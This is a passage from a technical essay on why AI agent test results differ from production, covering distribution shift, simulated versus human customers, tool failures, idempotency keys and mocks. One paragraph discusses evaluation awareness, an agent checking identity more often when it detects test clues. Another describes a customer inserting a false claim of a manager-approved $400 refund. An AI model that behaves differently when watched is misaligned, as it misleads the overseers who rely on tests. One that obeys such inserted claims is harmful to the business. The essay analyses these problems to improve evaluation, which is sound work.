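If the tests include no gifts, P_test(x) is zero for every request about a gift, and its weight would require division by zero. Suppose gifts make up 5% of production requests, and reweighting predicts 86.8% success on the other 95%. If g is the agent's unknown success rate on gifts, its overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.868 + 0.05 × g.

Since g can be anything from 0 to 1, overall success lies between 82.5% and 87.5%, and reanalyzing the existing results cannot narrow that range. If 20% of requests were of untested kinds, the range would be 20 percentage points wide. The shop also has to find the 5% figure, most likely in its production records.

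A developer may reasonably expect the agent to handle gift refunds about as well as other refunds, since language models often cope with requests that nobody tested. That expectation assumes the two tasks are alike, and the weights provide no evidence that they are. Sugiyama and colleagues likewise offer their method for regions with few samples, not for regions with none.

The missing requests may be ordinary ones. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how lenders learn whether the applicants they accepted repaid their loans, but never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have. A shop that builds its tests from conversations its previous chatbot completed has much the same problem. The tests leave out the conversations the chatbot passed to staff, which were probably harder, and collecting more completed conversations would not help. When selection depends on the outcome as well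 as the input, it can produce any of the three kinds of shift.

### Inputs that the agent creates

Earlier tool calls and their results stay in the prompt, so the input at step 5 of a run depends on what the agent did at steps 1 to 4. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write d_π^t for the distribution of states at step t when a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) has chosen every earlier action. A different policy gives a different distribution, even with the same customers.

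In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The training data contain only the situations the expert encountered, and a driver who stays on the road provides no examples of steering back onto it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a robot that learns to repeat its previous action, because in the demonstrations the previous action nearly always predicts the next one. This works well on recorded data, but when the robot drives, its first mistake becomes part of the input to its next decision, and the errors compound. The paper notes that error on recorded data and performance on the road can then differ dramatically.

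Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would have reached. After its first mistake it is lost, and every later action is wrong. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in a task of T steps it leads to T − t + 1 wrong actions, counting itself. The expected number of wrong actions is

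Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≈ εT(T + 1)/2,

where t runs from 1 to T and the approximation holds when εT is small. The total grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell's general bound is T²ε on top of whatever the expert's own errors cost, and some problems do show growth of that order.

With a 1% error rate, the lost learner takes about 2.0 wrong actions on average in a 20-step task. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the average would be 0.2. The chance of making at least one mistake is 18% in both cases. In a 40-step task, the lost learner averages 7.2 wrong actions, compared with 0.4 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

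The total cost also depends on whether the system can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, in which ε is now the error rate on states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, an expert could look again, so u is small. If it sends money to the wrong customer, even an expert may be unable to get it back. In the worst case, u grows with T, and the bound is quadratic again.

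In their training method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to its data. They used it to train players for a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, consulting the expert this way cannot do better than plain imitation.

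These results concern training, but they also apply to one way of testing agents. A developer might take transcripts of successful runs, cut each one at some step and score the agent's next action. This measures ε only in the states of successful runs, so it misses what happens after a mistake. OpenAI's replay of real ChatGPT conversations has a mild form of this problem, since the previous model wrote the earlier replies. A test that runs the whole loop is better because the agent's own actions determine which states it reaches, and the final score includes the consequences of its early errors.

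Even so, the agent reaches those states inside the environment model. Suppose the test database always returns one account per customer, while the live one sometimes returns two. The agent picks the wrong account, and every later prompt in that run contains an order nobody asked about. A single unfamiliar tool result has led to a series of states that no test visited. The lost learner in the derivation is a worst case and doesn't describe current agents. A capable model may notice that the item doesn't match the complaint and search again, so that little harm follows.

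The agent's actions can also change the inputs it receives later. Over several months, its notes and refunds build up in the records that later runs read. Tests that start from a clean environment, as Anthropic recommends, include none of this history unless the developer adds some to the starting state. If customers learn that the agent approves claims without a photo, they will also submit more claims without one.

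### Four borderline cases

If a provider replaces the model with a newer version while customers keep sending the same requests, the agent changes but the distribution of requests does not, so this is not distribution shift. The developer has to rerun the tests because s(x) changes with the agent, and no weighting of the old results can describe the new model. The newer model may well choose different tool calls and so reach unfamiliar states, but that shift results from the update. A developer who blamed new failures on unfamiliar inputs would look for the cause in the customers' requests instead of the update.

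Raising the context limit is also a software change, but it can expose the model to new inputs. For example, if the harness used to shorten any history above 100,000 words and the new limit is 500,000, the model may now read histories five times as long as any in the tests, even though customers are asking for the same things. This is a covariate shift in the model's inputs, into a range the tests didn't cover. If customers then start attaching a year of emails because the agent accepts them, the requests have shifted too. If no history ever came near the old limit, raising it changes nothing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish shift from its causes, and a new limit is best seen as a possible cause.

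Hostile inputs also count as distribution shift. A customer might add a line to a message stating that a manager has already approved a $400 refund. If the tests contain nothing like it, production includes inputs that had zero probability in the tests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss spammers and network intruders in these terms and note that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. Unlike other users, attackers choose inputs because the agent handles them badly, and they repeat whatever works. Even a trick that rarely works will probably succeed if an attacker can try it often enough. Average success on last month's mix of requests is therefore the wrong measure of security.

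The hardest case to classify is a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell from its input that it is in a test and not in production. The clues might be a customer called Jane Doe, an order numbered 12345 or a database with only six products. The ability does no harm by itself, but it makes test results misleading if the agent behaves differently when such clues are present. For example, if an agent verified the customer's identity in 99% of runs with these clues and 80% of runs without them, the tests would show a 99% verification rate when the shop's actual rate was 80%.

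Formally, this is covariate shift. The agent can tell test inputs from production inputs better than by guessing, so their distributions, P(x), must differ. But if the clues appear in every test and never in production, the two sets of inputs don't overlap, and no valid weights exist for adjusting the test results to match production. Matching the mix of simple requests, complex requests and gifts would not help either, because the agent is responding to a feature unrelated to the refund. The same shift would do no harm if the agent checked identity equally often in both settings. The developer can therefore either remove the clues from the tests or train the model to ignore them.

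## How far test inputs are from real ones

To measure how much worse an agent does when its inputs change, researchers need to compare its success rate on test inputs with its success rate on inputs that people send, using the same tools and grading. Many studies of realistic tasks report only the second rate. A low score in these studies may mean that the agent would do worse in production than in its tests, or only that the tasks are hard.

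The closest matched comparisons come from customer service, where researchers have replaced a benchmark's simulated customer with a person and left everything else alone.

### Simulated customers and people

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier, and talks to the agent until it signals that the matter is finished. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers. They covered all 165 airline and retail tasks with three separate groups of participants, and the agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

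The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and with one its success rate reached 77.8%. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations and get 36. Four smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

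The transcripts suggest why people are harder to serve than simulated customers. In the air purifier task, one participant typed only a name and a postcode, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer. GPT-4o answered the agent's first request in full sentences, adding that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one polite message. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% of their words into their first two. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people did.

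Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six scores. Four of the scores compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, it scores

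100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which scores 48. Its rate of short messages scores only 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success with the simulator to its success with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the absolute difference in each band, and average the differences, weighting each band by its number of tasks. The sixth compares the ratings simulators and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards. The table shows the index for some simulators, with the average outcome difference beside it. The first row compares groups of participants with one another.

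| Who plays the customer | Similarity index | Average difference in agent success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. For a developer who wants to predict a success rate, the last column matters more, and it doesn't always match the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, yet it came about as close to the human success rates as one group of participants came to another. Since outcomes make up only a sixth of the index, a simulator can gain points by imitating habits that don't affect whether a refund goes through. Developers also can't rely on choosing a newer or more capable model, because outside the GPT series, general capability did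 not reliably go with a higher index.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a real user by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. As they intended, it became less polite. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average difference in agent success grew from 18 points to 29. They tested one prompt on 50 tasks, so another prompt might work.

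The human baseline also has weaknesses. Participants acted out a script, and a run passes only if the database ends in one particular state. If a participant forgets to mention one of two items to return, the run fails even though the agent did everything it was asked. A real customer who forgets something may write again. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out badly acted conversations, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

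The grader's verdicts also often differed from those of the participants, who judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The same grader scored both sides of the comparison, so its faults don't explain the 14-point gap by themselves, but an inflexible grader may penalise people's less predictable conversations more heavily.

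Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests estimating the combined effect of such faults by multiplying the shares of validity that remain after each one. A benchmark that loses 30% of its validity to flawed tasks, 20% to simulation and 25% to grading would keep at most 42%. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it is a poor way to correct a success rate because it ignores errors that offset each other. For example, a simulator that makes tasks too easy raises the score, which can hide the effect of a grader that fails good conversations.

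Zhou and colleagues also tried an agent built on Gemini-3.1-Pro and found that five simulators ranked in roughly the same order of similarity. They did not test that agent with people, so the 14-point figure applies only to GPT-5.2. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2, and a stronger agent may lose fewer points when a customer is terse or vague.

### Which tasks simulation makes easier

An earlier experiment on the same benchmark appears to contradict part of this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a much older model, on all 115 retail tasks with four different customer simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. The rates varied by nearly nine points even though the agent, tools and tasks stayed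 the same. Some of that variation could be due to newer simulators having seen the benchmark during training.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose them, they ran the agent five times on each task with GPT-4o as the customer, and took three tasks from each of the six possible results, from no successes to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. They conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

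Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, describe simulated customers as an "easy mode", and the average results from Seshadri and colleagues agree with this. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks from each level, so the average simulated success rate on their 18 tasks is 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, so simulation overestimated success by about five percentage points overall. For the four levels not quoted above, the simulated average was 60%, and the average with people must have been about 50% to produce the overall figure. The hardest level is therefore an exception to a general pattern of overestimation.

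Part of that exception probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail it five times in a row about one time in three, so a group of tasks chosen for five failures will include some that the agent failed by chance. It would do better on these in a retest, even with the same simulator. If the true success rates of all the tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that had failed a task five times would succeed on the next run one time in seven, or 14%. The observed 30.8% is about twice that. The rest may be because the simulated customer misread some instructions in the same way every time and people didn't.

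Luck explains much less of the result on moderate tasks. Under the same assumption, a task with three successes in five would have a 57% success rate on a retest, well above the 39.0% that people produced.

The two experiments still differ on the size of the overestimate. The 14-point figure comes from the simulator that overestimated success the most out of 31, while the five-point figure comes from a single simulator and 18 tasks chosen to spread evenly across difficulty levels. With that single simulator, GPT-4o's agent succeeded 67.8% of the time on the full set of retail tasks, so the full set has a larger share of easy and moderate tasks than the 18 do. Reweighting the 18 tasks to match the full set would probably widen the five-point gap.

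The size of the gap between simulated and real results also depends on who the customers are. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. On average, simulation was about right for the white speakers but overestimated success with the Black speakers by 11 points. Among participants over 55 in these two groups, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower figure is based on only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

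Harder tasks can't explain any of these gaps, because people and simulators had the same tasks. The customer's messages and their timing differed. If the refund agent's developer sorted requests only into kinds such as single items, split orders and gifts, and reweighted the test results to match the mix of real requests, the estimate would miss this difference, because a report of a cracked kettle is the same kind of request whether the customer writes it in one complete paragraph or six fragments.

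### Prompts from other months, groups and places

Real users' messages also vary by period, user group and place, so last year's production records may be a poor substitute for this year's. Seegmiller and Preum measured these differences in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 whose contributors received free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. They used only the opening message and reply from 479,000 English conversations. On the similarity scale they found most informative, which has a maximum of 1, random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05.

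What people ask a model can therefore change substantially within about a year. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of representative prompts. The later prompts tended to be longer and have more explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes.

They tested whether such changes hurt performance, but only in small models trained on prompts from one period, group or place. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B this way, then gave each copy prompts from a different period, group or place. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better than those of a copy trained on data that matched the test prompts. Over 192 combinations, the mismatched copy lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

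That figure is easy to misread as a 73% fall in performance. It is a rate of defeats, which can be high even if each losing answer is only slightly worse. It also averages very different results:

| What differed | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

(The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.) For changes over time, the mismatched model was not far from even.

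Differences in similarity don't explain the differences in defeat rate. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods, yet the mismatched models lost about twice as often across groups as across time. Part of the reason may be that both models in the comparisons over time trained on some of the same months, while in the other comparisons their training data came from entirely different groups or places. Repeated templates may also have helped the matched models, since a model trained on one group's prompts could have seen prompts very similar to the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts, but that would not remove prompts that differ by one word.

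Both models in each pair answered the same prompts, so harder tasks do not explain the results. The results show the harm from a mismatch between training data and use, not between tests and use. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its past customers' messages has reason to worry about them. They are little help in predicting how a refund agent built on a large general-purpose model would perform, and the experiment included no tools and no conversations beyond the first reply. The similarity scores are more useful for such an agent, because they are a reason to collect new test prompts regularly, whatever model answers them.

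### Tasks from companies' own work

Another way to narrow the gap is to take test tasks from the businesses that use agents. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of seven companies and produced 94 tasks in six occupations. They deliberately kept the vagueness of the original requests. In one hiring task, the agent reads 24 résumés and picks six candidates. Some criteria are factual, such as an internship of more than three months, but another is "passion for cutting-edge technology". The score depends on how well the agent's choices match the candidates the company interviewed.

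Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. They describe the low scores as evidence of a substantial gap between research benchmarks and production.

The scores don't establish that. To show a fall, Lu and colleagues would need results for the same agents on comparable tasks with conventional, fully specified requests, graded the same way. Without them, 64.41 measures how hard the tasks are and how strict the graders are. On the hiring tasks, for instance, no combination scored above 38.91. If the company interviewed six of the 24 candidates, picking at random would score 25 on average. An experienced recruiter from another company might disagree with many of the company's choices, in which case even a very good agent could not score near 100.

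Hard tasks can still make an agent's success rate fall in production if its developer left them out of the tests. A company that tested its agent only on tidy requests would probably see such a fall when it gave the agent tasks like those in AlphaEval. A company that had tested its agent on AlphaEval would already expect a score in the sixties, so the same work would not create a gap between its tests and production. Some companies can't make this comparison. About a quarter of the 27 that Lu and colleagues surveyed had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents.

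Several companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their standards as agents improved. This is concept shift, because work that passed early in the project might have failed a few months later. Lu and colleagues also found that a model's results in one product did not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in Codex, 11 points lower than in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. Three repeated evaluations of the best combination varied by only about two points either way, so differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The harness and its instructions differed between products, while the companies' requests stayed the same.

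Comparisons between benchmarks are similarly ambiguous. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis called Exgentic, which compared how six benchmarks rank the same agents and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. At 0.32, an agent's rank on one benchmark accounts for about 10% of the variation in ranks on the other. That is a good reason not to choose a refund agent from a coding leaderboard, but it doesn't explain why the rankings differ, because the benchmarks vary in subject, difficulty, grading and noise all at once.

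The industrial-agent competition from the previous section comes closer to a before-and-after measurement. On the planning tasks, teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower in the hidden evaluation than on the public leaderboard. The hidden tasks may have been less familiar or just harder. Teams may also have adjusted their agents to raise their public scores, which would have made those scores too high and led to a drop even if both sets of tasks came from the same distribution.

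### The same tasks under different settings

An agent can also behave differently on the same requests when a developer changes its settings. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied this in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* using playbooks, which are short sets of instructions that a stronger model distils from an agent's earlier runs. A shop might add one to its refund agent's prompt after reviewing a month of failed tests.

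One playbook came from a search agent with a context window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Lin and colleagues gave it to another model, Qwen3-32B, with a window of 128,000. Over 150 pairs of runs at the longer limit, the share of runs that repeated an identical search query was 17.3% without the playbook and 39.3% with it. The average number of tool calls rose from 10.4 to 24.7. Accuracy barely moved, from 45.3% to 46.7%, so a test that graded only final answers would have missed most of this change. On one question about the ages of two Olympic sisters, the model with the playbook finished in three tool calls at the shorter limit but made 100 at the longer one, where it kept sending near-duplicate searches.

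Both the 17.3% and the 39.3% measure the playbook's effect at the longer limit, so by themselves they can't show what changing the limit did. At the shorter limit, the same playbook raised Qwen3-32B's tool calls by 12%, compared with 136% at the longer limit. The questions were the same at both limits, so harder questions don't explain the difference.

It is still doubtful that the mismatch between old and new settings caused the problem. At the longer limit, the model that supplied the original runs made only 9% more tool calls with the playbook. And when Lin and colleagues made a new playbook from runs in the new setting, Qwen3-32B's average rose further, to 36.1 calls, which a mismatch can't explain. Any instructions that encourage the model to keep searching may simply have more effect when the limit is longer. Lin and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it centres on a single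 playbook.

Their temperature experiment, which used tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, had a clearer result. At temperature zero, one playbook raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 35.0% to 41.9%. At 0.3, the same playbook lowered it from 36.2% to 20.2%. Each figure averages five runs of the task set. A developer who tested this agent at zero and released it at 0.3 would see its success rate fall by about half. The tasks would be identical, so this drop, like one caused by a model update, would not be distribution shift. The larger Qwen3-32B benefited from the playbook at both temperatures, so the risk may be greater for small models.

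When Lin and colleagues changed the subject of the tasks instead, the average effect was small. They moved playbooks between airline, retail and telecom customer service, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. A playbook raised success by 3.3 percentage points on tasks from its own field and by 1.6 points on tasks from the other two, a difference of 1.7 points (95% interval 0.25 to 2.97). The harm on a single task can be much larger, however. In one airline task, which they chose as an illustration, a telecom playbook cut the success rate from 62% to 12% because it led the agent to send the customer a certificate that the task did not call for.

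## How tools fail, and why tests leave the failures out

The experiments in the previous section changed the customer, the prompt or the agent's settings, but the tools always worked. On live systems, tools also fail. The refund agent's order lookup may time out, the payment service may reject a request, or a search for one customer's orders may return every customer's orders. The correct response depends on whether the failure is visible or silent, whether it is temporary or persistent, and whether the action took effect.

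| Failure | Visible or silent? | Passes or persists? | Did the action take effect? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Visible | Usually passes | Unknown | Repeat a lookup freely, but repeat a payment only with protection against duplicates |
| Rate limit | Visible | Passes | No | Wait as long as the service asks, then retry |
| Expired credentials | Visible | Persists until someone renews them | No | Stop, and ask for new ones |
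| Renamed parameter | Visible if the service rejects the old name, silent if it ignores it | Persists | Not if the service rejects the request; otherwise perhaps in the wrong form | Correct the request and the tool's description |
| Truncated results | Often silent | Persists | The search ran, but some records are missing | Compare the number of records with the reported total, and fetch the rest |
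| Stale data | Silent | Passes when the copy catches up | An earlier change may have taken effect without showing yet | Read the main record, or wait and read again |
| Ignored filter | Silent | Persists | The search ran without the filter | Change the filter's value and check that the result changes |

An agent that keeps retrying with expired credentials wastes calls, while one that gives up at a rate limit abandons a refund that would have gone through a minute later. Waiting before a retry can also fail if every agent waits the same amount of time. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes 100 agents running in parallel when a simulated model provider briefly returned an error. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is to lengthen the delay after each failure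 and add a random amount to it.

An action may have taken effect even when the agent receives an error message. A service can carry out a request and then return a server error, or time out halfway through a batch. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists five possible outcomes of an uncertain request: it never ran, it ran, it will run later, it ran in part, or it ran twice. A request can also run twice without any error if the network delivers it twice.

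### The refund that pays twice

Suppose the cracked kettle was part of a $120 order, so the agent requests a partial refund of $40. The payment service pays the customer, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, and the harness reports a timeout to the model. The agent sends the request again. The service treats it as a new refund, and the customer receives $80.

The order was large enough to cover both payments, so the service did not reject the second. Repeating a full refund is often harmless, and in Li's simulated billing service, repeating a refund changes nothing. *Idempotent requests*, a developer guide from the payment company Clearpay, warns specifically about partial refunds because a retry can go through as a separate refund.

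If an agent never retries after a timeout, the customer gets nothing when the first request failed to reach the service. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the request arrived. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat is harmless or the agent has proof that the first attempt did not run.

The agent could look for that proof by listing the order's refunds. This works if the list is current and the service has finished with the original request. But the request may still be waiting in a queue, and Li proves that checking before retrying is then unreliable. Suppose the agent always completes the refund within ten minutes of a timeout when the original request never ran. It can do so only by sending the request again. If the original is instead slow and will run in an hour, the agent sees the same information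 until it retries, so it retries here too. When the original runs, the order is refunded twice.

Waiting solves the problem if the delay has a short, known limit. If the payment service completed or dropped every request within two minutes, the agent could wait two minutes, plus any lag in the list, and then check. Few services publish such a limit. In a simulation where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, Li found that waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

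The better remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking a ticket closed is idempotent, but adding a comment or issuing a partial refund is not. To make the refund safe to repeat, the harness creates a unique key before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without issuing another refund. This works even if the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry.

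The key must identify the refund, not the attempt. In Li's experiments with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, such as the old key with "-retry1" added, and both produced duplicates. The agent also has to send the key with the first attempt. When it didn't, 68% of retries produced a duplicate.

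In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the time, rounded to an interval. A harness that uses this method should store the key, because if it recomputes the key after the interval has ended, the retry gets a new one and can pay again. If the interval is long, two genuine $5 refunds for two broken mugs in one order could share a key, and the customer would receive only one.

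Services also differ in how they treat keys. The payment company Stripe saves the first response whether the request succeeded or failed, so a retry after a saved server error returns the same error. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, reusing a key with different parameters causes an error, and the company may delete keys once they are 24 hours old. Reusing a deleted key starts a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stopping to find out what happened. Clearpay's refund keys work for more than 24 hours.

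### Successful responses to the wrong question

After a timeout, the agent knows something went wrong, but a silent failure gives it no warning. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent malformed requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. On one people-search service, a search for the seniority "vp" at companies of size "51,200" (51 to 200 employees) found 28,417 people. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it found none. With the size written as "51-200" instead, it found 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Every response carried a success code.

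Whether a mistake produced an error depended on how the service published its rules. When the accepted values were in the schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters, all 111 malformed requests produced an explicit error. When the values were only in descriptive text, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently. All the requests passed through a gateway run by a company the researchers are affiliated with, and the gateway's own validator produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore shows that software can enforce machine-readable rules, but it is weak evidence of how the vendors' own servers would have handled the same mistakes. A shop that calls those servers directly might get no error.

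Public research databases have the same weakness. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public APIs, the interfaces programs use to call a service. They sent each one an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error much harder for an agent or a user to spot.

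Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits silently returned fewer records than requested, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The researchers made the mistakes in the requests on purpose, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would make them.

To measure the consequences, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 invented records on a local server and asked agents how many matched two or three conditions. In some runs, a fault in the server made it drop the last condition. In others, it treated "and" as "or" or reported at most five matches. Each faulty response had a success code and a normal format, and repeating the query returned the same wrong number. The server returned only counts, so the agents could not inspect the records. Dip and colleagues had seen real APIs ignore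 filters, but they modelled several of the other faults on plausible bugs.

Their automatic checks ran in the harness and sent extra queries to the same service. The main one relies on the fact that, for any condition, the records that meet it and the records that don't must add up to the total:

count(kettles, damaged) + count(kettles, not damaged) = count(kettles).

If 20 of 500 kettle orders are damaged, the counts of damaged and undamaged orders should add up to the total (20 + 480 = 500). If the service ignores the damage filter, both counts are 500 and no longer add up to the total. A simpler check changes a filter's value and flags the filter if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the real APIs. A third check compares each parameter with the API's published list before sending the request. A mistyped value passes this third check, but the two counting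 checks together flagged all 15 mistyped values Dip and colleagues tried, with no false alarms on the correct spellings.

The main check did less well on unfamiliar faults. After finalizing their method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without an agent. The faulty server returned wrong counts in 132 of 216 tasks. The harness withheld 79 of the wrong counts, but it also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts, because a fault can spoil the extra queries while leaving the original count right.

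The other 53 wrong counts passed because the faults affected the total and its parts in the same way. If a search for "kettle" also returns kettle descaler, the damaged and undamaged orders still add up. The equation can also fail when the service is working correctly if some records have no value for a condition, since an order with a blank damage field may appear in neither count. And no check of this kind can detect that the agent wrote the wrong query. When Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from real APIs, the main check would have caught only eight. In 38 cases, the equation held because the wrong query was the source of the error.

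### What mocks leave out

A mock returns whatever its author expects the real tool to return. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates mocking with a payment test. The code under test tries up to three times to authorise a card payment, retrying after a timeout. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second, and the test passes if the code reports success after exactly two calls. In the paper, the test catches a bug that causes a needless third call.

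But the mock is also built on the assumption that a timeout means the bank did nothing, so its first call times out without changing anything. A real bank might have authorised the payment before the connection dropped. The code that passes this test would then authorise it again, because it sends no idempotency key. Running the same test more times would not reveal this, because the mock keeps no record of payments.

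Mocks can also go out of date, as Hora and Robbes (2026) warn in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* They found that in 2,168 software repositories, 36% of coding agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. The extra mocks weren't necessarily bad, but Ning and colleagues give some reason to doubt the quality of agents' mocks. In 165 tasks, mocks from coding agents were more likely to run than those from language models alone, at least in Java, but they didn't reproduce the intended behaviour any more faithfully.

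Simulating a tool from its documentation has a similar limit. As Li, Guo and colleagues point out, no documentation mentions that a service will silently discard a parameter, so a simulator built from that documentation won't discard it either.

Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, describe what happened when one developer used a coding assistant to build an application that grades exams with a language model. The application had several hundred automated tests. Four features passed the full suite and an automated check of the interface, then failed in use:

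- A document preview showed a security error, because real browsers block the method it used.
- A feature that generates text produced nothing, because a length limit cut off the model's response. The tests used a mock model.
- A feature that overwrites saved content destroyed it when the model returned an empty response.
- A plot from a student's notebook was too large for the real model's API.

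All four failures occurred where a mock had replaced the browser, the language model or the software that connects to the model. The application used the language model as a tool, and at least two of the failures were silent tool failures, because an empty response is not an error. Tests with a mock model that always returns a sensible paragraph would miss those two.

This is one developer's project, and Weber and colleagues chose incidents that had escaped the tests or changed how they worked, so it can't show what share of failures come from mocks. Several hundred tests missed their worst defect, though no mock was at fault. Edits to one exam appeared in another because of a mistaken assumption about how the application identified questions.

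### Small accounts, light traffic and fresh credentials

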